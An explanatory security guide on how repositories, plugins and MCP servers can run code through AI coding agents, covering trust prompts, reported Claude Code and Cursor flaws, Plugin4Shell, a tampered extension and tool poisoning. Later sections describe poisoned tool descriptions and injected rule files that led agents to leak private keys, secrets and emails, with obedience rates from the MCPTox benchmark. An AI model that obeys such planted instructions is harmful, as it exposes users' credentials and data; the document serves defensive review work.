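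In a hypothetical example, a reviewer checks the JavaScript repository for a public library's room-booking website, whose developers use VS Code and Claude Code. The reviewer clones it without submodules, reads the files in a text viewer and finds nine entries that can start a command, in six files.

| Entry | What sets it off | How ordinary code review would probably treat it |
| - | - | - |
| package.json: the project's own install script, which switches on the team's Git hooks | Install | Settings |
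| package.json: approval for an image library's install script | Install | Settings |
| package.json: the test command | A developer or an agent runs the tests | Settings |
| A shared Git hook that checks spelling | Commit | Code |
| VS Code tasks: start the website locally | Opening the folder | Settings |
| Development container: install the dependencies | Creating the container | Settings |
| Claude Code settings: a hook that prints the project's conventions | Session start | Settings |
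| Claude Code settings: a hook that runs a formatting script | File edit | Settings |
| A workflow that runs the tests on GitHub's servers | Push | Code |

By this count, ordinary review would treat seven of the nine as settings. The classification is a judgement, and a team that reads package.json carefully might count four instead of seven. The shared Git hook counts as code because it is a script, and the workflow counts because many teams already require approval for changes to it. A dependency scanner would check the image library, and some would also read the workflow, but they would probably report nothing about the other seven.

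If a developer trusts the folder, the website starts as soon as VS Code opens it, and the conventions hook runs when the Claude Code session begins. Both commands run before the developer types a request. Installing the dependencies runs two more, one of which turns on the shared Git hook, so a commit that ran no script before the install will run one afterwards. A developer who works in the container may not choose when to install them, because creating the container starts the install.

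None of the nine entries looks malicious, but the reviewer still has to read the code they run. The formatting hook runs a script elsewhere in the repository, and the image library's install script comes from a package outside it. The reviewer adds both scripts to the reading list, with the library's exact version, and puts the commit hash at the top. The list is valid only for that commit because later changes may add entries.

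## Deciding whether to trust a newly opened repository

Many of the commands on a reviewer's list start only after the developer accepts a trust prompt, which an agent or editor shows before acting on a newly opened folder's settings. In Claude Code, accepting the prompt once covers every hook in the repository's settings. Developers usually see the prompt before they have read any of the code, so reviewers need to know what accepting it permits and whether the agent waits for that acceptance.

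### What the prompt asks and what a yes unlocks

Trust prompts tend to be short and general. *TrustFall* (2026), by the security company Adversa AI, found that Claude Code's prompt asked, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" VS Code asks whether the user trusts the folder's authors. These questions are about a project or a person, but the answer determines which programs may start. A developer can know a library's author well without knowing what the library's settings run.

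Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* says that VS Code opens an untrusted folder in Restricted Mode, which disables or limits AI agents, the terminal, tasks, debugging, some of the folder's settings and many extensions. The user can still read and edit files. Trusting the folder lifts all these restrictions at once. Microsoft warns that Restricted Mode can't stop a malicious extension the user has already installed.

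VS Code used to ask users whether to trust a new folder when they opened it. Since the June 2026 releases, it has opened new folders in Restricted Mode with a banner, and the user can trust the folder later or never (GitHub, 2026). Zed, another code editor, also starts every folder restricted, although tools the user has installed globally still run, according to Zed's *Worktree trust*.

Command-line agents differ in what they restrict before the user trusts a folder. In an untrusted folder, Gemini CLI doesn't connect to MCP servers or load custom commands, and it requires approval for every tool call even if the user has turned on automatic approval, according to Google's *Trusted Folders*. Claude Code's restrictions depend on the setting. Anthropic states that rules allowing an action, extra plugin marketplaces and most environment variables in project settings take effect only after the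 user trusts the folder. Rules that forbid an action or require a prompt apply immediately, which is sensible because a restriction from an untrusted source can do little more than obstruct the user's work. A few settings never take effect from a repository, such as the one that starts a session in the mode that skips permission prompts, which project settings can't do since version 2.1.257.

Trust can also cover more than the folder being opened. In VS Code, trust extends to subfolders, and users can choose to trust a parent folder. According to IBM's *Workspace trust*, the trust prompt in its agent Bob offers the parent folder as one of three answers. Someone who accepts that offer for the folder where they keep all their work won't see a trust prompt for the next repository they clone into it.

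### Ask first, then load

In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, a report for the code-analysis company Sonar, Nizry recommends that an agent wait until the user has confirmed trust before doing anything that executes commands or loads potentially dangerous settings. IBM says that Bob also asks before it loads any project-specific configuration.

A safe agent would start with only the user's and the organisation's settings. Before applying any of the repository's configuration files, it would ask the user whether to trust the repository. It could read those files as plain text first, so that the prompt can name them. If the user declined, the agent would continue without the project settings or quit. If the user agreed, it would load them, and only then start programs or contact servers on the repository's behalf.

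A coding agent can act on a repository's settings too early even if it runs no commands before the user trusts the repository. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) describes a flaw in which Claude Code read the permission mode from project settings before deciding whether to show the trust prompt. A malicious repository could therefore keep the prompt from appearing. Adversa AI reports that Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.53.

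Ordinary helper programs can also run a repository's code before the user is asked about trust. Nizry found that Claude Code ran Git before asking, and that a repository's Git configuration could use this to execute code. Version 2.0.34 removed the Git command responsible, but 2.0.50 still ran several others, and Nizry found a way to exploit one of them. He also found that some project settings could start a command before the prompt. Anthropic had patched all of this by 16 December 2025, in version 2.0.71. VS Code and JetBrains' editors had fixed very similar Git flaws years earlier. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), published in November, records another case, in which code in a project could run through plugins for the package manager Yarn.

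A user has no practical way to notice such a mistake, because the prompt looks the same whether or not anything has already run. The decision to trust a repository therefore also depends on the agent's version.

### Check Point's three findings

Donenfeld and Vanunu's research for Check Point covers both kinds of failure: a prompt with too little explanation, and an agent that acted before the user responded. They reported three flaws in Claude Code over about three months in 2025. To exploit each one, an attacker needed only to control a repository's configuration files and have a developer start Claude Code in a copy of the repository.

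The first flaw Donenfeld and Vanunu reported concerned hooks. The trust prompt said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". They took this to mean that it would ask again before executing anything, as it did whenever the model wanted to run a shell command. When they accepted the prompt, a harmless test command in a session-start hook ran immediately. The session then looked normal.

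Anthropic responded by making the warning clearer, without changing what Claude Code could do once the user accepted. Its advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), says that the old prompt "did not properly document" that answering yes would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without further confirmation.

The researchers next reported that Claude Code could start MCP servers before the user answered the trust prompt. By then the prompt warned about these servers, but project settings could also approve them in advance, a convenience meant for teams. With that approval in place, the researchers' test command ran while the prompt was still on the screen. MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10. Anthropic changed Claude Code so that these servers can't start before the user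 approves, whatever the project settings contain.

The last flaw exposed the user's API key, which Claude Code sends with each request to Anthropic's model. Project settings could change the address these requests went to, and Claude Code sent several of them before the user had answered the trust prompt. Whoever controlled the new address would have received the key, and the requests also seemed to contain file names and recent commit messages. The attack didn't require any hook or other command to run on the developer's machine.

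A stolen API key can also harm the owner's colleagues, because Anthropic lets a team's keys share a workspace and its files. Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that an attacker with one key could read and delete colleagues' uploaded files. The attacker could also run up charges or use up the team's storage. Anthropic's fix was to send no API requests until the user confirms that they trust the repository.

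| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Advisory or CVE record | First fixed version |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Hooks ran after a prompt that didn't mention them | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 29 August 2025 | 1.0.87 |
| MCP servers started before the user answered (CVE-2025-59536) | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 3 October 2025 | 1.0.111 |
| A redirected address exposed the API key before consent (CVE-2026-21852) | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 21 January 2026 | 2.0.65 |

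The dates come from Donenfeld and Vanunu, who published the full account on 25 February 2026, after Anthropic had fixed all three flaws. The versions come from Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* for the hooks flaw and from MITRE's records for the others, including *CVE-2026-21852* (2026). CISA assessed each CVE on the day its record appeared and listed no known exploitation of either flaw.

Some of the dates don't agree. GitLab dates the first advisory to 3 September 2025. If version 2.0.71 was out by 16 December, as Nizry's account implies, the fix in 2.0.65 was probably available before 28 December. A machine's version number is therefore a more reliable guide than these dates to whether it was exposed.

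### Has a user who trusts a folder accepted its hooks?

Anthropic and Adversa AI disagree about what a user consents to by accepting the trust prompt. The dispute began with MCP servers. In spring 2026, Adversa AI reported that a repository could still approve its own servers, which then started as soon as the user accepted the prompt. Anthropic declined to treat this as a vulnerability. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic's position is that the prompt is the security boundary for all project-level configuration, and that a user who accepts it has consented to everything in that configuration. On this view, CVE-2025-59536 was a flaw because the servers started before the user answered the prompt. If they start afterwards, the boundary is working as designed, and the same reasoning applies to hooks.

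There is a good case for this position. The Git developers' design document on shared hooks makes a similar argument, that developers will probably build the project and run its code anyway. Asking about each hook would make shared settings less convenient, and people may read each prompt less carefully as the number grows. Anthropic calls this prompt fatigue and tries to reduce it elsewhere in Claude Code. Displaying a command doesn't reveal what is in the script it starts. A single boundary is also easy to test, by checking whether anything ran before the user answered. Outside researchers found most of the flaws above this way. Google's Gemini CLI similarly unlocks its full functionality in a folder once the user trusts that folder.

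Adversa AI doesn't dispute Anthropic's right to draw the boundary there, but objects that the prompt doesn't make clear what users are agreeing to. According to the prompt, Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here", but a program started from the settings isn't confined to that folder. An older version of the prompt warned about MCP servers and let users continue without them, but Claude Code 2.1 removed both the warning and the option.

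Adversa AI compared the trust prompts in four command-line agents in May 2026. Gemini CLI's prompt listed the project's MCP servers by name. Cursor's mentioned MCP servers without listing them, and the prompts in Claude Code and Copilot didn't mention them. All four had yes selected by default, so the user only had to press Enter.

The advisory on hooks supports Adversa AI's side of the argument. In August 2025, Anthropic treated an unclear prompt as a security problem and rewrote it, even though the hooks in question ran only after the user accepted it. If accepting the prompt counts as consent to everything in the folder, however the prompt is worded, it is hard to see why the wording needed fixing.

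Adversa AI also called Claude Code's warnings inconsistent. Claude Code showed a separate red warning, with "No, exit" selected, when project settings tried to switch off permission prompts, but not when they approved MCP servers. Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces and that the red warning is an additional layer of defence. It has since stopped project settings from switching off permission prompts. As of November 2026, its documentation also describes a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers, though some sessions skip it. Hooks have no separate prompt and are covered by the general trust decision.

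The trust prompt in Vibe, Mistral AI's coding agent, lists the configuration files it has found. Mistral AI warns that the prompt doesn't analyse these files and tells users to review them like any other code. Approving a list of files isn't informed consent to each command, but a careful user can see from the list which files to review.

Adversa AI's point matters more to someone judging a review than where the vendor sets its boundary. A developer's approval gives the agent permission to run the hooks, but it doesn't show that anyone has read them.

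On a build server, an agent may run a repository's code without anyone having approved it. According to Anthropic's documentation from August 2026, Claude Code disables trust verification when it runs non-interactively, and Google says Gemini CLI can't display its trust prompt in such an environment. Adversa AI found that Claude Code started a project's MCP servers on a build server without asking anyone. Adversa AI advises teams to run agents there only on branches whose changes someone has already reviewed, and to keep production keys off those machines.

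### Codex asks again for each hook

Codex comes closer to what Adversa AI wants, at least for hooks, because of the separate approvals described earlier. OpenAI introduced them in stages. According to Datadog Security Labs, version 0.122.0 stopped loading hooks from untrusted projects, 0.129.0 began checking each hook's definition against the one the user had approved, and 0.131.0 added a full review screen at start-up.

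OpenAI points out that installing a plugin doesn't approve its hooks either. A command-line option whose name begins with "dangerously" skips the approvals for a single run. It is intended for automation that has checked the hooks another way, so a reviewer who finds it in a team's scripts should ask how the team checks them.

The extra work for users seems modest. The library's repository would need two approvals for its agent hooks, and another whenever a colleague changed a hook's definition. In return, the user sees the command before it runs, which a general trust prompt doesn't offer. But a user in a hurry can approve a list of hooks as quickly as they would approve a folder.

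These approvals cover only hooks. Datadog Security Labs found that a trusted project can run code in Codex without declaring a hook, as it can in Claude Code.

### Why people say yes

A developer who opens a repository normally has a reason to want it working, and an attacker can supply that reason. The fake recruiters mentioned earlier do this in a campaign that Microsoft calls Contagious Interview, which has been active since at least December 2022. They claim to work for cryptocurrency trading firms or AI companies. Microsoft's *Contagious Interview* (2026) describes how they convincingly imitate a real hiring process, with an initial approach, technical discussions, an assignment and follow-up messages. For the assignment, the recruiters ask the candidate to download a project from a well-known hosting site and run it.

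In the older form of the attack, the candidate installed and ran a malicious package. In more recent cases, a VS Code task installed a backdoor once the candidate had trusted the author. The attackers then looked for passwords, cloud credentials, signing keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Many of the targets already worked as developers at enterprise software providers, media companies and other firms, so a job application could expose their current employer.

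The candidate was badly placed to answer the trust prompt. Microsoft says job seekers are highly motivated and under time pressure, which makes them less suspicious. A candidate who answers no can't complete the assignment and may worry about seeming difficult. The request to open the code also seems normal, because genuine employers send code to candidates too.

Malicious repositories can also come from people a developer trusts. Trend Micro's *Void Dokkaebi Uses Fake Job Interview Lure to Spread Malware* describes a campaign in which a victim's repositories infected other developers. Those developers saw the malicious project as coming from a real colleague or an established open-source maintainer. They could honestly have answered yes to both prompts quoted above, the one about trusting the project and the one about its authors.

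VS Code's newer default should help people who only want to read a project, since they can now do so without answering a prompt. It helps job candidates less, because they eventually have to run the project. A company can give staff a safe place to run unfamiliar code, so they don't have to choose between refusing the task and risking a work computer.

### Before opening an unfamiliar repository

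The order of these steps matters because reading the settings helps little if an outdated agent or editor has already acted on them.

1. **Update the agent, the editor and Git.** Claude Code 2.1.53 and later contain the fixes for the Claude Code flaws described above. Automatic updates deliver them to most users, but anyone who updates by hand should check the version. An up-to-date agent can still have unfixed flaws, as some did when Manifold Security published GitSpawn, so the remaining steps still apply.

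2. **Get a copy without starting an agent in it.** Clone the repository without submodules and read it in a plain text viewer, or in VS Code with the folder left in Restricted Mode. First check that no parent folder is already trusted. VS Code's documentation suggests one folder for trusted repositories and another for those still under evaluation.

3. **Read every settings file that can start a command.** For each command, ask whether this kind of project needs it, and follow it to any script it runs. Look as well for settings that approve something in advance or change where the agent sends its requests. A local settings file deserves a question if it arrives with the repository. Adversa AI advises reading the contents of these files and not just checking for suspicious scripts, since a settings file can hold an entire program.

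4. **Consider how the repository arrived.** Microsoft's warning signs include a newly created account or repository, shortened links, an unusually complicated set-up, and instructions to turn off security controls or trust an unknown author. If the project supposedly comes from a colleague, ask them through another channel.

5. **Open unknown code in a disposable environment.** Microsoft recommends a virtual machine that keeps nothing afterwards and has no access to production systems. Datadog Security Labs recommends a disposable environment even when a quick manual review finds nothing. The agent will still need a key for its model, so use a separate one that can be revoked without disrupting other work. Don't rely on a prompt inside the environment, because VS Code automatically trusts a running Docker container that it attaches to. Files can also come back out. Docker's *Workspace trust*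 notes that, by default, changes an agent makes in one of its sandboxes appear on the host computer immediately, and advises treating them like a contribution from a stranger.

6. **Answer for this folder alone.** Decline any offer to trust the parent folder. In Codex, read each hook before approving it. Later changes to the repository need their own review.

Anyone who has approved a repository they now doubt should assume that its commands ran. Adversa AI advises replacing every credential that the machine could reach, even if the agent's logs show nothing unusual.

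## Approving plugins and their updates

A reviewer can approve a repository at one commit and review it again when it changes. Plugins are harder to control because the agent may install the next version automatically, months after anyone last read the code. A plugin's hooks also run in every project where the user has enabled it, so a bad update can affect more work than a bad commit to one repository.

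### From a catalogue entry to a running hook

A plugin marketplace is mostly a list of plugins, each with a source for its files, typically a Git repository. That repository often belongs to the plugin's author, so the people who run the marketplace may not control the code. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all fetch plugins with Git.

| Step | What happens | Who sees it |
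| - | - | - |
| Listing | Someone adds the plugin to the catalogue, with or without a fixed version | The marketplace's maintainers |
| Installation | A user chooses the plugin | The user |
| Download | The agent fetches the files | Nobody |
| Registration | The agent adds the plugin's hooks to those it already runs | In Codex, the user, who has to approve each hook; in Claude Code, nobody, unless the user opens the hooks menu |
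| Update | The agent fetches a newer version, without asking if automatic updates are on | Nobody, except that Codex asks again about new or changed hooks |

Users usually have to make a decision only when they install a plugin. Red Hat, a business software company, points out in its August 2026 security guidance for Claude Code plugins that users agree to the install, not to each hook, script and server that comes with it. It adds that most developers install plugins without reading any of the source. Red Hat offers no measurement for this, but the process gives developers little reason to read the source.

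Suppose a user installs a plugin whose only hook formats code after an edit. Six months later, the plugin's author adds a second hook that runs at session start. With automatic updates on, Claude Code will run the new hook in a later session without requiring approval, while Codex will skip it until the user approves it. If the author changes only the script behind the formatting hook, Codex will also run the changed script without requiring new approval.

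A background check on the author doesn't cover the other people who could make such a change. Someone could take over the author's account, the marketplace's maintainers could point the entry at a different version, or whoever runs the download servers could replace the files.

### What commit pinning promises

Git gives every commit a 40-character hash calculated from the commit's contents and history, so changing a single file produces a different hash. With commit pinning, a marketplace records the hash of a reviewed version, and the agent should install that version even if the repository has changed since. An attacker who takes over the author's account can add new commits but can't alter the reviewed one without changing its hash.

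A pin doesn't show how carefully anyone read the code. The marketplace's maintainers can still move the pin to a newer commit, which an agent with automatic updates will then install. The pin also covers only the plugin's own files, not a server that a hook contacts or a package that a script downloads each time it runs.

Where the marketplace supports one, a hash is a safer way to specify a version than a branch or a tag. An entry that names a branch installs whatever code is newest there. A tag is a label that maintainers attach to a release, and Red Hat advises users to install from tags when a plugin offers them. However, JFrog's *Stop Treating Coding Agent Plugins Like Settings* warns that maintainers can move a tag to different code. Red Hat tells maintainers to protect their tags against this, but users can't enforce that in someone else's repository.

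Published accounts disagree about whether marketplaces pin plugins to a fixed version. Red Hat wrote that the Claude Code marketplace offers no pinning by content hash, and that anyone who reinstalls a plugin gets the current state of its default branch. A month later, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* described commit pinning as the industry's defense against malicious updates, in Claude Code and three other agents. Both accounts could be accurate if marketplaces can pin an entry but don't have to. A reviewer can check whether a particular plugin is pinned by looking for a hash in its catalogue entry.

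### Plugin4Shell

On 17 September 2026, three researchers at AIR Security, a company that sells protection for agent add-ons, disclosed a flaw in how four agents installed pinned plugins. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI each requested the pinned version but didn't check that they had received the reviewed code. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the agent install different code. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) says the agent would still report a clean install at the pinned commit. Sakis notes that the attack needed no click from the user if automatic updates were on.

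The flaw particularly undermined reviews by careful organisations. AIR Security describes the result as "review passes, the pin is written, and different code installs". Even if a reviewer had read every line at the right commit, the code that ran could have differed from the code they approved.

Constantin gives the state of each agent on 21 September 2026:

| Agent | State |
| - | - |
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
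| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix released |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the program |

The fix is a small check in the agent, which compares the downloaded code with the pin and stops if they differ. AIR Security argues that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem, because the agent interprets the pin on the user's machine. A marketplace could block one form of the attack by accepting plugins only from certain hosting sites, but this would exclude sites that the agents officially support. It also wouldn't help with Gemini CLI, which had a different variant of the flaw.

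Teams that use Claude Code or Codex should therefore install plugins only on these versions or later. For Copilot, a reviewer should first check whether Microsoft has released a fix since September. If it hasn't, the team can remove plugins whose repositories it doesn't control, or install them from its own copies. Teams that use Gemini CLI have the same two options.

Updating the agent doesn't show whether an earlier installation was genuine, and neither do the old versions' records, because those versions reported success either way. The simplest precaution is to delete third-party plugins and reinstall them with a fixed version of the agent. If a deleted copy differed from the pinned commit, the team should assume its code ran.

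The millions of affected agents that AIR Security reports are vulnerable installations, not machines that anyone attacked. To use the flaw, an attacker first needed control of a plugin's repository. That seems realistic, since AIR Security had earlier reported takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills, which 134,000 agents used. The company benefits if the danger looks large, because it sells its own marketplace, whose customers it says were unaffected. Still, there is little doubt that the flaw existed, since Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their agents.

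### The tampered Claude Code extension

Six weeks later, an attacker reached users through the download servers of Cursor's marketplace for editor extensions, which is separate from its marketplace for agent plugins. On 29 October 2026, the extension marketplace delivered altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor's *Security notice* reported that at most 5,000 users were affected.

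An early version of the notice listed only version 2.1.313. A revised version, which Cursor also published in Japanese as *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, adds 2.1.312 and specifies the Windows and macOS editions. A team that searched its machines using only the first notice could have missed copies of 2.1.312.

The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It tried to set up a lasting remote login for the attacker, and it sent out details such as the username and the names of environment variables, though not their values. Cursor says the remote login would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights. Removing the extension didn't remove everything it had installed, so Cursor told affected users to clean the machine and use a different machine to replace their credentials.

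The security company Phorion detected the altered extension, and Hall (2026) reported this the next day in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*. Cursor says its own monitoring detected the wider intrusion. Cursor removed the malicious copies, took the whole extension marketplace offline while rebuilding it, and had the attacker's server shut down.

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a supplier of model training and inference. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding-agent sessions, a few of which contained unredacted credentials. The attacker used those credentials to enter some of Cursor's internal tools and found more credentials there. One of these gave access to the cache from which the marketplace delivers extensions, where the attacker placed the altered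 copies.

Open VSX, the registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace, never had the malware, so anyone who checked the extension there would have found nothing wrong. Cursor says that Anthropic didn't publish the altered copies and that the attack didn't use a flaw in Anthropic's product. Heaton (2026) reports in *An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor* that Anthropic also denied it had been hacked.

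The malicious code was part of an editor extension, not a hook. It ran inside the editor's own processes, so a list of the agent's hooks wouldn't have shown it. Cursor says the attack didn't affect plugins from its marketplace. But plugins reach users in much the same way. The user trusts a publisher's name, a server delivers the files, and the program may install a newer version in the background. An attacker with similar access to a plugin marketplace could have delivered a hook under a trusted name.

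Many organisations keep a list of approved extensions and block the rest. Heaton supports such lists but points out that one wouldn't have helped here, because the altered copies had the real extension's identifier. He recommends a delay on new versions instead. Cursor lets a team's administrator set how many hours a version must have been public before anyone can install it, but leaves this off by default. Heaton estimates that any delay above about 12 hours would have kept the bad versions out.

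A delay works only if the attacker releases a new version and someone else finds the problem in time. If the attacker had altered a copy of a version that was already a week old, a one-day delay might not have stopped the attack. Heaton's other suggestion, to allow only a specific version of important extensions, has a similar weakness. An attacker can reuse a version number for altered contents, although the hash would change.

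### Red Hat's advice to maintainers and users

Red Hat's guidance covers an earlier step, the repository where a plugin's authors write and release it. The company says Claude Code's plugin marketplace has no central vetting or code signing, and that plugins run without a sandbox. If an attacker gets malicious code into the branch that users install from, anyone who then installs or updates the plugin can receive it.

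Most of the advice therefore concerns who can change that branch. Red Hat recommends that at least one person besides the author approve every change, or two people for sensitive files, with no exceptions for senior maintainers. Automated checks should block changes that contain passwords or unsafe code. Maintainers should publish releases with short-lived credentials, so that there is no permanent key to steal. Red Hat also asks for a document stating what data the plugin reads and sends, so that users can recognise unusual behaviour.

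Red Hat suggests that users spend five minutes checking whether a second person reviews changes to the plugin's repository, whether the project makes tagged releases, and whether it gives a contact for security reports. It says they should then read any session-start hook and the skill files in full. Red Hat thinks a session-start hook should be boring, and that one that reads credentials or contacts a server needs an explanation.

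This check measures how careful the maintainers seem to be. Red Hat admits that a determined attacker could build a repository that passes every part of it. The check is still useful for deciding which plugins to reject early. If one person can change a plugin without review, an attacker needs to compromise only one account to reach every user.

Red Hat also cites a public demonstration by the security company PromptArmor. In Red Hat's summary, a malicious hook bypassed the prompt that asks the user to approve an action, and an indirect prompt injection then caused Claude Code to send out the user's files. Injected text alone leaves the user a chance to refuse the action, but a hook that approves the action removes that chance. The injected text doesn't have to be in the plugin, so a reviewer should ask for a strong reason before accepting any plugin hook that approves tool calls, even if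 the rest of the plugin looks harmless.

A plugin can also create a risk by accident. Red Hat describes a report by Pluto Security on Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace. Hookify read rule files from the open project and passed their text to the model through a trusted channel. Anyone who could add a file to a repository could therefore influence the model of a Hookify user who opened that repository. In tests with Claude Opus 4.6, all five sample texts made the model leak environment variables and other secrets, and the model flagged none of the texts as an injection.

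Anthropic closed the report as working as designed, on the grounds that a user who trusts a folder also trusts the instructions in it. It took the same position in the dispute with Adversa AI. Pinning wouldn't have helped, because Hookify's own code was genuine. To find this kind of problem, a reviewer has to note which files a plugin's hook reads and who can write to them.

### Choosing a policy and accepting its cost

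A team can restrict plugins in several ways. The table shows what each policy prevents and what it costs.

| Policy | What it prevents | What can still get through | Main cost |
| - | - | - | - |
| Allow only named marketplaces | Plugins from unknown catalogues | Bad updates and altered copies in an approved marketplace | Staff have to request anything else |
| Mirror plugins internally | Any version that the team hasn't accepted | Whatever the team's reviewer misses | Someone must review each version, so fixes arrive late |
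| Switch off automatic updates | Silent changes to installed plugins | Bad code in a new installation or a manual update | Fixes wait until each user updates |
| Approve each new hook | New or changed hooks that start without a decision | Changes to the scripts that hooks run | More prompts, and a changed hook stays off until someone approves it |
| Delay new versions | Bad versions that others discover in time | Slower discoveries and altered older versions | Every fix arrives late by the length of the delay |

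Allowing only named marketplaces takes the least work, but its safety depends on how those marketplaces choose their plugins. Hookify came from an official marketplace. Approving individual plugins within an allowed marketplace is safer, but the administrator has to keep the list of approved plugins up to date. A repository's settings can add marketplaces once the user has trusted the folder, so the restriction should come from managed settings where the agent supports them.

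Mirroring gives a team the most control, provided that the mirror contains the plugin's files. If an internal catalogue still points to the author's repository, the author, or an attacker with the author's account, can exploit a flaw like Plugin4Shell. JFrog, which sells a registry for agent plugins, offers signed versions that nobody can alter and a record of which machines downloaded each one. After an incident, a team could use that record to find the machines it needs to check. JFrog describes scanning for known vulnerabilities as a future feature, and a person still has to decide whether a version is safe.

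A mirror may also need a different setup for each agent. JFrog's registry can act as a marketplace for Claude Code, while for Cursor and Codex a separate command-line tool checks and installs the plugins. JFrog says Cursor's own team marketplace accepts only GitHub sources. A company with several agents should test whether developers can still install plugins from elsewhere, since a mirror protects only developers who install through it.

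For a small team, switching off automatic updates may be enough. One person can read the changes once a week and tell colleagues which version to install. Without an agreed version, two developers may run different code under the same plugin name, as JFrog warns of teams that follow a branch. Leaving automatic updates on isn't safe even for a plugin with no hooks, because the next version may add one. In Codex, the separate approval reduces that risk.

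Requiring approval for each hook can also disable protections. For example, a plugin may supply a hook that stops the agent from editing a password file. If an update changes that hook's definition, Codex won't run it until the user approves the new version. An organisation that depends on such a hook should move it into managed settings, where hooks don't need the user's approval. In Claude Code, administrators who allow only managed hooks can copy the few plugin hooks they want into the managed settings and maintain them there.

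Delays to security fixes are harder to avoid, because any policy that delays a malicious update also delays a useful one. If a publisher repairs a flaw like Hookify's, a team with a mirror remains exposed until someone approves the repaired version. The fix for Plugin4Shell came in the agents, so a team that delayed agent updates as well as plugin updates would have kept the flaw that made its pins unreliable. But on 29 October, the developers at risk were those whose editors promptly updated the Claude Code extension.

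Heaton argues that waiting a day to install an update does almost no harm. That is probably true of most updates, but not of a fix for a flaw that attackers are already using. A reasonable compromise is to delay updates by a day and name someone who can waive the delay after reading the publisher's security notice. A team that mirrors plugins needs the same arrangement, with a second person to cover absences. It should also decide beforehand what happens if neither person can review an urgent fix in time. Disabling the plugin until one of them can is often safest, unless the team relies on it for protection.

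## Approving MCP servers

Plugins can include MCP servers, and users and repositories can also add them directly. Approving a server that runs on the developer's machine means approving its launch command, much like approving a hook. Red Hat warns that local servers may execute any code. Every server, local or remote, also supplies text that the model reads, including a description of each tool and the result of each call, and the model may obey instructions in that text. A reviewer has to check both the code a server runs and the text it supplies, because either can be hostile when the other is harmless.

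### Launch commands and MCPoison

A project's MCP settings give each local server a name, a command and usually some arguments. The command often runs a package manager that fetches and starts a published package. If the command doesn't specify a version, it may later start a different release even though the repository hasn't changed.

Some agents offer to install a local server with one click. The Model Context Protocol project requires them to show the exact command first, untruncated and with all its arguments. This lets the user check the command during installation, but someone may edit the server's configuration entry later.

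Until July 2025, Cursor tied the user's approval of an MCP server to the entry's name and didn't check whether the command had changed, as Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) reported for Check Point in *CVE-2025-54136*. Anyone who could edit an approved entry could therefore replace its command with one that would run on a colleague's machine, without a new prompt, each time the colleague opened the project. Unlike Claude Code's MCP consent flaw, which let servers start before the user had answered, this flaw, which the researchers named MCPoison, relied on approval the user had already given for a different command.

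Check Point reported MCPoison on 16 July, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. Cursor didn't mention the flaw in the release notes, but Charikov and colleagues confirmed that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a prompt. According to Tenable, nobody had exploited the flaw before its disclosure. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 out of 10, while Intruder's *CVE-2025-54136*, a copy of the official record, gives 8.8. Exploiting the flaw required write access to the repository or to files on the victim's machine.

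The new prompt covers the settings entry. A change to the script or package that the command starts presumably doesn't trigger it.

### Descriptions that give orders

When an agent connects to a server, it requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an explanation of its inputs, and the harness gives all of this to the model. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) described how a server could hide instructions in these descriptions, an attack it called tool poisoning. Users typically saw a simplified version of the text, while the model received the full text.

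Invariant Labs tested Cursor with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool's description led the agent to read the user's private login key and MCP settings and pass them to the server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the key in it. In another test, the adding tool's description led the agent to send every email to the attacker through a trusted server's email tool, even when the user had specified a different recipient.

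A malicious server can cause harm even if the model never calls its tools. A reviewer also has to consider which other servers the agent will be connected to, because a malicious calculator without email access can still misuse email by influencing a tool that has it. Researchers have also turned poisoned tool descriptions into hooks, which run regardless of what the model decides.

Tool descriptions can also change after approval. The protocol lets a server change its tool list during a connection. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification says that servers that support change notices should send one, but a malicious server can leave it out. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes a demonstration against a WhatsApp server in which a separate, malicious server gave a harmless description at installation and switched to a hostile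 one after its second use.

Servers can also label their tools, for example as read-only or destructive. The Model Context Protocol (2026) calls these labels hints, and agents must not rely on them unless they trust the server. A reviewer shouldn't accept a "read-only" label as evidence of what a tool does.

### How often models obey

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured tool poisoning on a larger scale, using 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools and 1,348 test cases. In each case, a poisoned tool was added to the model's prompt next to a real server's tools, and the model was given an ordinary request. An attack counted as successful if the model tried to use one of the legitimate tools to do what the poisoned description said.

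Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses on average. The highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that altered one detail of a call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, but still in under 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually just ignored the planted text.

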